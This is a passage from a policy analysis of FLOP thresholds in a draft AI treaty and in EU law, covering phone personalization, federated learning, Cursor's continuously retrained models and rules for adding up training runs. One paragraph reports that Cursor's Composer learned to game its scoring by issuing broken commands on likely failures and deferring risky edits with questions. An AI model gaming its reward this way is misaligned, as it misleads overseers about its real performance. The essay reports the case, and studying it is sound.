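Many business tools use far less computing. A software company might sell an assistant to banks and train a separate adapter on each bank's documents. Its servers can keep one copy of the original model and load the right adapter whenever a bank's employee asks a question. If the model has 70 billion parameters and a bank supplies 50 million tokens, training takes about 4ND:

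4 × 70 billion × 50 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 700 times below the reporting threshold. Unlike a phone's owner, the software company holds every customer's adapter on its own servers and isn't limited by battery life. It could train an adapter on a thousand times more data if a customer paid for it. The adapter's file would be no larger, so an inspector could learn little from its size about how much training went into it.

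Banks can also train a shared model through federated learning. Suppose ten banks train a fraud detector with 100 million parameters on a combined 10 billion tokens of transaction records. Training would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP across all ten banks, or about 1/1,700 of the threshold. Because a fraud detector outputs little more than a score for each payment, it poses no more of the risk the treaty addresses than a keyboard model does.

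The same arrangement could train a much larger model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored facilities. Suppose 20 hospitals each have a server with eight H100s, half that limit, for a total of 160. Running at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, and ignoring delays between sites, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about two and a half days and 10²⁴ in eight months. A model that finds tumours in scans is unlikely to need nearly this much computing, but a language model trained on medical records might. Each hospital would stay below the chip limit while taking part in a training run that the agreement prohibits.

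### Coding assistants trained on live use

Cursor trains two kinds of model on its customers' behaviour. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

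In a simplified version of their scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when the programmer is more than 25 percent likely to accept it. The method requires programmers' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can calculate the next one. A cycle of release and update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

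Cursor's Composer model reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a task. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and converts their reactions into scores. It then uses the scores to adjust all of the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results haven't become significantly worse.

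Cursor measured the benefits for Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. The model's edits remained in the customer's code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day may accumulate many of them.

The later versions, Composer 2 and 2.5, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. On an independent index of coding ability, Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 65. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), before releasing Composer 2, Cursor continued Kimi's pre-training on a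 large dataset that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If a cycle used 5 billion tokens once each, it would take about 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. Cursor would reach that threshold after just over two days of such cycles, so its duties would depend on whether the treaty counts cycles separately or together. If Cursor did need approval, the agency would have 30 days to respond under the earlier draft treaty, which is enough time for 144 cycles.

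### Phone personalization or continued training

A training cycle for Composer uses roughly as much computing as a day of training for Meta's 2024 recommender, so FLOP alone can't distinguish them. The model's abilities before the update are a better guide to the danger. Another day of training makes a recommender slightly better at predicting clicks. Composer can already write and run software, and more training might improve it at tasks that matter to the treaty, including AI research.

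Kimi K2.5 almost certainly took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would have passed that level after about 5.2 trillion tokens, and the Llama and Qwen models listed in *UberWeb* used between 9 trillion and 36 trillion. Each Composer cycle therefore adds training to a model that the draft agreement would probably not allow anyone to build today.

Another reason for caution is that routine updates can change how a capable model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues found that Cursor's model, Composer, learned to exploit its scoring. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to postpone risky edits by asking the user questions. Engineers noticed and corrected both problems, but a five-hour update cycle leaves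 little time for outside review.

Tab is closer to a phone keyboard, since it suggests an edit and waits for the programmer to accept it. But it is one shared model on a company's servers, and Cursor can change its size or purpose without changing anything on users' devices. An adapter trained on one bank's documents resembles phone personalization when the dataset is small, but less so as the dataset grows or if the company merges what it learns from many customers into one model. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations, which would combine a customer's private data with a model that can act on its own.

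### Whether to exempt recommenders

The best argument for an exemption is that a recommender's output is narrow. It scores videos, products or ads, and those scores don't help anyone build superintelligence. It also learns mostly who clicked on what. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, the right item was among the top 100 suggestions 11.6 percent of the time for a model given only descriptions of the content, and 35.6 percent for one that used people's past interactions. General knowledge was also a poor substitute. On a standard test of movie recommendations, a language model without special training scored 6.91, according to their slides, compared with 18.9 for the best recommender known in May 2024.

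An exemption would also avoid disrupting a large industry. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current, safe AI applications, and recommenders are among the most widely used. Without an exemption, Meta might have to freeze its advertising models or ask American and Chinese inspectors to approve their training. Governments would probably be less willing to accept the treaty if it threatened the income of some of their largest companies for little gain in safety.

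The first argument against an exemption is that these systems use hardware that can also train language models. Cursor trained Composer 2 on NVIDIA B300 chips, and PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention* reports tests of GEM's software on B200s, which belong to the same generation. The software also overlaps, since Meta's engineers adapted FlashAttention 4, a widely used program for attention, the operation a network uses to relate the tokens in a sequence to each other. A company with several thousand GPUs for ads could therefore switch them to a language model without buying new chips.

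The switch would take some work. Meta found that tools for training language models didn't transfer directly to GEM, partly because people's activity histories vary so much in length. But some of Meta's improvements would probably help either kind of model. For example, a change to how GPUs exchange data sped up GEM's training by about 5 percent and has little to do with advertising. If recommenders were exempt, companies could end up funding research that makes language models cheaper to train.

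The boundary between recommenders and language models is becoming less clear. *PLUM* (2025) describes a method for turning pre-trained language models into large-scale recommenders. Such a system might output only a list of videos, but its weights started as a language model's and may retain some of that model's abilities. If a treaty exempted every recommender, a developer could train a general model further under the exemption by selling it as a video recommender.

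An exemption is therefore much easier to justify for a recommender trained from scratch on clicks and other user actions than for one that starts from a language model. Even a recommender trained from scratch would need its own rule, because the largest ones already exceed thresholds that a phone keyboard will not approach. The exemption could also cover only the training, so that the GPUs stay in monitored facilities. Meta could then update its ad models every minute, and inspectors could still check that the same chips weren't training a chatbot.

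## Computing thresholds as a de minimis exemption

A de minimis threshold is a quantity below which a rule does not apply because the activity is too small to matter. If a treaty exempts every training run below 10²² FLOP, keyboard updates are exempt because they are small, and inspectors do not have to decide whether the software is really a keyboard. A treaty that exempted keyboards and recommenders by name would have to define both, and then keep adding products as companies invented them.

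The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several reasons why computing suits this purpose. Training a model always requires computing. A developer can estimate the amount before a run starts, and someone else can check it afterwards. More computing also tends to produce a more capable model. Because the largest runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts small companies and university researchers.

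### Why the draft starts at 10²² FLOP

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they based their thresholds on existing models and the chips that people own.

Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the compute used to train strong models from mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). The drafters wanted room for error because they expect better algorithms to make each FLOP more productive.

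The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so few hobbyists would own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming they use 8-bit numbers (FP8) and run at 50 percent of their theoretical speed.

The arithmetic is easy to check. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and twice as many, 1,980 trillion, with 8-bit numbers. Sixteen of them at half speed therefore perform:

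16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 = 1.584 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

The ban threshold is 100 times higher, so reaching it takes about 731 days, or two years. With 16-bit numbers, both times would double. The draft doesn't count operations in the smaller format at a reduced rate, because Article II(4) uses either the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

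Someone with unmonitored chips could thus reach the reporting threshold in a week, which the drafters accept, but reaching the ban's threshold would be impractical. The separate post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP is less secure, because the same 16 chips could reach it in 73 days. The drafters say the limit on unmonitored chips might have to fall to eight, which would extend this to about five months.

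The band above 10²² FLOP also lets the agency watch medium-sized runs, so that it could notice when algorithms improve and adjust the thresholds. It would learn very little about such improvements from keyboard models, which is another reason not to make anyone report them.

### The European Union's two tests

The draft agreement's thresholds are fixed amounts of computing. European law uses a fixed amount to decide which models it covers and a percentage to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on legal duties.

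The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a fixed amount. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The test isn't conclusive, and a model trained only to play chess or able only to transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

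The level comes from the AI Act, which associates generality with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission estimated that training eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Three months earlier, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* had proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP, after deciding that its smallest examples, which universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative. Much of a threshold like this depends on which models the drafters choose to compare, even though it can look like a technical finding.

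The percentage applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models in the Act's highest risk class and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this leaves most fine-tuning outside the rules. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

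The European Commission chose a percentage so that the rule would treat large and small models equally. Training on the same data costs 100 times more computing if the model has 100 times more parameters, so a fixed limit would allow much less fine-tuning of a large model. With a percentage, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × N × new tokens) ÷ (6 × N × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

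The company therefore exceeds the limit under the one-third rule if it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. Training an adapter takes about 4ND operations instead of 6ND, so the company could use about half as much data as the developer before reaching the limit.

None of this applies to developers who update their own models. The European Commission treats all of a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer must keep its documentation current but never has to determine whether an update has created a new model. The Commission originally suggested a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for this case as well, but dropped it from the final guidelines.

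### The 15 percent proposal

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes a lower percentage to solve a different problem. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold and then fine-tuned it well past that point.

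Counting all fine-tuning would close the gap but would heavily burden regulators. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore add fine-tuning to a model's computing total only when it exceeds 15 percent of the computing used in the original training, whether in one run or several.

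They derived the figure from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which measured how a language model's loss falls as training grows. The loss has a standard deviation of about 1 percent, so it must fall by about 2 percent before anyone can be 95 percent confident that the model has improved. In the formula they use, loss falls in proportion to computing raised to the power 0.15. The increase in computing needed to cut the loss to 98 percent of its earlier level is then:

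0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more computing, which they round up to 15 to avoid false alarms.

The calculation is sound, but it shows when an improvement becomes detectable, not when it becomes dangerous. It also uses data from ordinary training, while fine-tuning often concentrates on one skill. Pistillo and Villalobos cite UL2R as an exception, a method that drastically improved a language model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original computing. The 15 percent threshold is therefore more useful for spotting a developer who is retraining a model under another name than for finding every risky update.

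### A small update to a very large model

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or 0.2 percent of the original amount. The draft agreement prohibits this because it is twice the cap on post-training. Under the European rule, the company could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it took on a developer's duties. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for modifying models of this size, so it would not have restricted the update either.

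The table applies each test to this update and to three from earlier sections. It assumes that Google used 10¹⁸ FLOP to pre-train the keyboard model and that the bank's 70-billion-parameter model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens. It uses the two percentages without the other conditions in each rule.

| Update | FLOP | Share of original training | Draft agreement | One-third test | 15 percent test |
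|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated keyboard run | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 75% | Exempt | Caught | Caught |
| Adapter for one bank | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0002% | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| One cycle of Cursor's Composer | 10²¹ | Under 0.1% | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Fine-tuning a 10²⁶ FLOP model | 2 × 10²³ | 0.2% | Prohibited | Exempt | Exempt |

On their own, the percentage thresholds would cover the keyboard but not the largest update. In practice, neither rule would apply to the keyboard, because it isn't a general-purpose model under European law, and Pistillo and Villalobos would only add its fine-tuning to a total that is still far below 10²⁶ FLOP. But a treaty that exempted updates by percentage alone would give the largest allowance to whoever started with the most powerful model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, an allowance of one third would be 33 times the amount at which the draft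 agreement bans all training. European law can allow this much because it mostly requires documents and risk assessments, and because the original developer still has duties of its own.

A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't depend on what the model could already do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If a method like UL2R worked on this model with 0.1 percent of that compute, the run would take 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the level at which the draft requires a report.

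Drafters could reduce this gap by adding a second threshold for powerful starting models only, set as a percentage of the computing used to train the original model. For example, anyone modifying a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP might have to report an update that used more than 0.1 percent of that amount, even if it used less than 10²² FLOP. The keyboard and the bank's adapter would both stay exempt. But inspectors would need to know how much computing went into the original model, which developers often don't publish.

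### Quantity limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms control treaties have long used numerical limits. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that numbers prevent disputes over how to interpret words. That treaty limited a dangerous activity, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers many chemicals that ordinary factories use, is a closer precedent for exempting harmless activities.

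One of these is thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor that manufacturers also use in inks and dyes. Part VII of the convention's Verification Annex requires a declaration from any plant site that produces, processes or consumes more than 1 tonne of it in a year. Routine inspections start at 10 tonnes. The limits are lower for more dangerous chemicals. For BZ, an agent that causes delirium, they are 1 kilogram for a declaration and 10 kilograms for inspections. For phosgene, which the chemical industry uses in very large amounts, Part VIII sets them at 30 and 200 tonnes.

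Under the convention's separate rule for mixtures, a factory generally doesn't have to declare a mixture that contains a low concentration of a Part VII chemical, unless the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it pose a risk to the convention's purpose. The drafters used concentration, a relative measure, and total weight, an absolute one, to cover each other's weaknesses. For example, a tanker of weak solution may contain enough of a chemical to pose a risk, even though a small bottle of the same solution does not.

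The quantity limits also exempt factories only from paperwork and routine inspections. Article II defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose, so someone who makes a few grams of a poison to kill people breaks the convention, even though no factory would have to declare that amount. The AI draft similarly restricts certain research regardless of size. A treaty could go further and forbid deliberately using exempt updates to build a prohibited system.

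The comparison fails in one respect that matters a lot for thresholds, because 10²² FLOP of training produces a more capable model every year. A tonne of thiodiglycol still makes as much mustard gas as it did when the convention opened for signature in 1993.

### How long the keyboard stays exempt

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research with a similar estimate, in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of computing every nine months, or a factor of 2.52 a year. At the threefold rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce in just over four years what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep exempting only models as weak as those it exempts now, the treaty would have to lower its threshold by the same factor every year.

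Eventually the threshold would reach the keyboard. If the threshold starts at M times the keyboard's computing and falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until they meet is:

years = ln(M) ÷ ln(r)

The federated keyboard run was about 13,000 times below the threshold. If that margin shrinks by a factor of three each year, it lasts about 8.6 years (ln 13,000 ÷ ln 3, or 9.47 ÷ 1.10). The table also gives results for the upper estimate of the keyboard's computing and for a federated adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was only 28 times below the threshold. The three fastest rates are assumptions used to test the rule under harsher conditions, not measurements.

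| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Keyboard (13,000 times below) | Keyboard, upper estimate (3,300 times below) | Adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model (28 times below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.52 times | 10.2 years | 8.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 3 times | 8.6 years | 7.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 6 times | 5.3 years | 4.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 16 times | 3.4 years | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 times | 2.3 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |

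These figures assume that Google keeps training the same model on the same number of phones, and that the agency lowers the threshold in step with algorithmic progress. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. If the computing used to train the keyboard model doubled every year while the threshold fell by a factor of three, the gap would close by a factor of six a year, and the margin would last 5.3 years instead of 8.6. Google might also use better algorithms to train an equally good model with less computing, which would make the margin last longer. Every margin in the table would also last longer if the draft's restrictions on research slowed algorithmic progress.

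The draft doesn't lower the threshold automatically, so the keyboard would stay exempt as long as the agency left the threshold unchanged. But the exemption would then cover increasingly capable models. Once the threshold fell to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the 16 unmonitored H100s would cross it in 47 seconds, and an iPhone fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model at the speed measured in the earlier experiment would do so in under six days. No agency could review runs of that size. The parties to a treaty that relied only on a FLOP threshold would therefore have to choose, probably within a decade, between letting through more dangerous models and regulating people's phones.

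### Objections to counting FLOP

Many critics argue that computing is a poor measure of danger. When California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computing or on a system's actual risks. Pistillo and Villalobos cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who objects that a threshold rewards developers for staying under it, even if their models become no safer. They also cite Sara Hooker, who points out that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training FLOP.

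Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model, for example by training a new one on its outputs, can cut the computing needed by up to a factor of ten. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count the computing that trained the older model. Pistillo and Villalobos also estimate that letting a finished model use 100 to 1,000 times more computing than usual each time it answers typically makes up for about 100 times less training. A model trained with 10²² FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10²⁴.

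Capabilities can also appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is just above the draft's reporting threshold. Arithmetic is harmless, but the example makes it harder to argue that models just above a threshold will resemble those just below it.

The same article gives the usual answer, which is that a threshold should act as a filter, selecting models for a closer look so that other tests can decide whether they are dangerous. It also recommends a way of updating the number. Filtering is a good defence of the draft's middle band, where inspectors examine each run before approving it. It is less convincing for the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because the draft prohibits everything above that level, including low-risk recommenders, unless the agency makes an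 exception.

The objections are much weaker for the smallest updates. Suppose someone made a keyboard-sized run ten times more effective by reusing an older model, and gained another factor of 100 by letting the model compute for longer. Even if both gains applied in full, the run would be equivalent to 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP of ordinary training, still 13 times below the reporting threshold. The objections matter more for a company like Cursor, whose updates start from a much more capable model.

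## Which updates are added together

A company that updates a model every five hours may never carry out a single run of 10²² FLOP, yet its updates together could pass that total within two weeks. Whether it has to report them depends on the counting rule. A treaty could count each run separately, or add up all the training on one device, in one model lineage, by one developer or within one period. A model lineage is a chain of versions in which each starts from the previous version's weights.

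The inspectors' choice of which updates to add together can matter more than the threshold. Depending on that choice, the same training can fall hundreds of thousands of times below the reporting threshold or well above the level at which the draft agreement bans all training.

### A billion private copies

Suppose a billion phones each fine-tune a private copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on a million tokens of text, roughly the length of eight or ten novels. Each phone uses at most:

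6 × 3 billion × 1 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

A phone that trains only an adapter could use about a third less computation. At the speed Geyko and colleagues measured on an iPhone, the work would take just over three hours.

Together, the phones use 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 18 times the level at which the draft agreement bans all training and 180 times its cap on post-training. But no model has received more than 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is about 560,000 times below the reporting threshold. Ana's copy has learned from her text, and it doesn't change no matter how many other people switch the feature on.

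If inspectors added together all the weight updates that a developer's software makes on users' devices, they would have to prohibit on-device personalization, even though it produces a billion slightly different assistants that pose little danger.

Suppose the same phones use the same text to train one shared model through federated learning. The training still takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but all of it goes into one set of weights. That model learns from 1,000 trillion tokens, nearly 30 times the 36 trillion used for some of the most heavily trained open models. Treaty drafters have good reason to treat the two cases differently, but they can't distinguish them by counting phones or companies.

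### One model updated every five hours

The second example resembles Cursor's Composer, which the company retrains on its customers' reactions. Take a model with 32 billion active parameters, update it every five hours, and assume that each cycle uses a billion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per cycle

Each cycle uses about 1/52 of the reporting threshold. At 4.8 cycles a day, the developer adds about 9.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP daily. The total passes 10²² FLOP in about 11 days and the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in about 108 days. After a year it reaches 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

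An inspector who counted each run separately would find every cycle exempt, including the one on day 109, even though it starts from weights that already contain more later training than the agreement allows.

A developer could also use this method deliberately. Engineers routinely save a model's weights during training so that they can resume after a hardware failure. By stopping and resuming from saved weights, the developer could split a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP into 125 runs of 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, each below the reporting threshold, and end up with essentially the same model.

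### Comparing the units

The table applies the draft agreement's post-training thresholds to both examples. It assumes that each phone trains once a year and that the frequently updated model runs on 1,000 chips.

| What inspectors add up | A billion private copies | Model updated every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ (exempt) | 1.9 × 10²⁰ (exempt) |
| Each device or chip, over a year | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ (exempt) | 3.4 × 10²⁰ (exempt) |
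| Each model lineage, over 30 days | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ (exempt) | 2.8 × 10²² (report) |
| Each model lineage, over a year | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ (exempt) | 3.4 × 10²³ (prohibited) |
| Each developer, over a year | 1.8 × 10²⁵ (prohibited) | At least 3.4 × 10²³ (prohibited) |

Counting by device works for phones but fails in a data center, because the compute counted per chip falls as the developer adds chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over 1,000 chips comes to 10²¹ FLOP per chip, so the rule would favor developers with the largest clusters.

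Counting by developer has the opposite fault. A software company that trained separate adapters for 715 banks, at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, would reach the reporting threshold even though each bank's model had received only 1/715 of the total. The company could avoid reporting by splitting into subsidiaries, without changing the models.

A time limit on which updates are added together is useful only if it is long. Sixteen H100s running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. If inspectors added up only the last seven days, the total would never rise above 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the owner could train one model for years without reporting anything. With a 90-day limit, the frequently updated model's total would similarly stay at about 8.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the post-training cap, forever.

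Counting by lineage gives the most sensible result in both examples, but it treats maintenance as if it were progress. A recommender retrains partly to keep up with changing tastes, and much of what it learned two years ago may no longer affect its output, yet the lineage total still includes that old training. Any system that uses a lot of computing and never stops training will eventually reach a fixed cap, even if its abilities have barely changed.

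### Counting what goes into one set of weights

The examples suggest counting all the computing that goes into one set of weights. Each version's total is the total of the version it started from plus the computing used for its own training. Private copies are counted separately until someone combines them, and the merged model's total then includes the training of every copy in it.

A model's total is the sum of the FLOP from every distinct training run that contributed to its current weights. Suppose two teams start from a model that has had 5 × 10²¹ FLOP of later training, add 2 × 10²¹ FLOP each, and then average their weights. The correct total is 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, because the shared training happened only once. Adding the teams' totals would count it twice and give 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is over the reporting threshold.

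Compute used for the original training needs to be counted separately from later updates. SmolLM3-3B, the model Geyko and colleagues used, took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to pre-train. If that figure counted toward each phone's total, every owner would be above the reporting threshold before the first update. Since the draft agreement already sets a separate cap on post-training, the count for later training could start from zero when pre-training ends. For models that existed before the agreement, it could start when the agreement takes effect.

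A similar problem arises if the manufacturer fine-tunes the model before shipping it. If the fine-tuning uses 2 × 10²² FLOP, with approval, every phone starts with a total above the reporting threshold. The treaty could avoid a billion reports by applying the total only to the ban and requiring a new report only when training since the last approval exceeds 10²² FLOP. Each phone in the first example would then count only 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP toward the reporting threshold. The manufacturer would have to leave a little room below the cap for training on the phone.

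Under this version of the rule, the frequently updated model would need approval about once every 52 cycles, or about every 11 days, instead of every cycle. It would still have to stop after 108 days unless the agency made an exception. Article IV allows exceptions for activities that the Director-General considers safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. But the same article requires the developer to hand over all training data before a run starts, and a system that learns from live use doesn't have that data yet.

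Federated learning is simple to count because updates are merged in every round, so the model's total includes the training on every phone whose update was merged. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the company can still see how many phones took part and set a maximum number of tokens for each, which lets it calculate an upper limit on the total. Phones that drop out contribute nothing to the weights, but counting them anyway would simplify the records and raise the total only modestly.

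Copies that are merged later are a harder case. Suppose the billion phones upload their finished adapters, each with 3 million weights, and the company averages them. The averaging takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ additions, less work than one phone did during training. An inspector who looked only at the averaging would consider it negligible, even though it combines the results of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in one model.

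The draft agreement requires a report before a training run begins, but these phones may have finished training months before anyone thought of merging their copies of the model. The treaty would therefore have to require approval for the merge once the combined total crossed a threshold. In this example, a company could merge about 555,000 copies before it had to report and about 5.6 million before it reached the post-training cap.

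Those figures probably overstate what the merged model would gain. Copies that train separately for a long time can diverge so much that their average works poorly, which is one reason federated averaging merges them after short periods of training. The rule is stricter than it needs to be here, but this doesn't affect phone owners as long as their copies stay private.

### Resets, adapters and borrowed outputs

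**Periodic resets.** A developer could return a model to its original weights every ten days, just before its training reached the reporting threshold. If the developer really discards the updates, the total should return to its starting value, because the earlier training no longer affects the model. Restoring a phone's factory keyboard is a common example.

The reset is not genuine if the developer later recovers the discarded learning. The developer might save the difference between the old and new weights and add it to the restored model. This counts as a merge, so the old total returns too. Or the developer might train the restored model on the discarded version's outputs. A rule based only on weights would miss this transfer because no weights pass between the versions. When a developer trains a model on the outputs of its own discarded version, the old total should therefore carry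 over to the new model.

**Merged adapters.** Storing a thousand customers' adapters on one server does not combine them if the server loads only one customer's adapter at a time. If the company averages the 715 bank adapters from the earlier example into one, the result passes 10²² FLOP and the company must report it. The same should apply if the server keeps the adapters as separate files but runs them together to answer one question, because together they determine the output. A rule that depended on the number of files would be easy to evade.

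**Keeping the best copy.** A company might train many copies, test them and keep only the best. That copy's own total is small, but the company needed the others to find it. Article II(5) of the draft agreement suggests that they all count, because its definition of a training run includes large hyperparameter searches that update parameters. These searches train models with different settings to find out which work best.

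Choosing one copy out of a billion conveys only about 30 bits of information, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, whereas averaging the copies' weights can draw on every copy. But a company that installed the chosen copy on every phone and repeated the selection each night would be running an evolutionary training method. The safest rule is to count every candidate whenever an automatic test decides which weights are kept.

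**Another model's outputs.** Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters writes 10 billion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Writing takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token:

2 × 32 billion × 10 billion = 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Training the smaller model takes another 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for a total of 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The larger model's original training might have taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and it is difficult to decide whether the smaller model's total should include it.

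If a new model's total included the computing that trained any model whose text it learned from, a few pages from a leading chatbot would put it over the treaty's limit. AI-written text is now common on the web, so this would affect almost every new language model. If none of the computing behind AI-written data counted, a developer could pass a powerful model's abilities to a new one with far less computing than the first one took. The European Commission takes a middle course in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. The developer counts the computing used to write training data that isn't publicly available, but not the computing that trained the model that wrote it. This includes data the developer discards, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computing used to write all 100 counts.

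A treaty could reasonably adopt this rule for other companies' models and use the stricter one for a developer's own discarded versions. The discount would remain, however, and no FLOP-based counting rule removes it completely.

### Cumulative computing in European and Californian law

Published figures for a model's training compute are a poor guide to the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning.

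Article 51 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the highest risk class if the "cumulative amount of computation" used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, says this total includes pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. But the recital refers to methods meant to improve the model "prior to deployment," so it is somewhat unclear whether the total also includes updates to a product that keeps learning after its release.

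Where the law is unclear, the European Commission favours counting the updates. Under its guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts and then monitor it throughout the model's lifecycle, which includes the time the model is in use. A developer that later crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. A court could still follow the recital's narrower wording.

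The European Commission dropped a limit of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP after its consultation. The limit would have worked badly for continuous training. If it had applied to the combined compute of successive updates, the model in the second example would legally have become a new model every 16 cycles, or a little over three days, and would have needed separate documentation each time.

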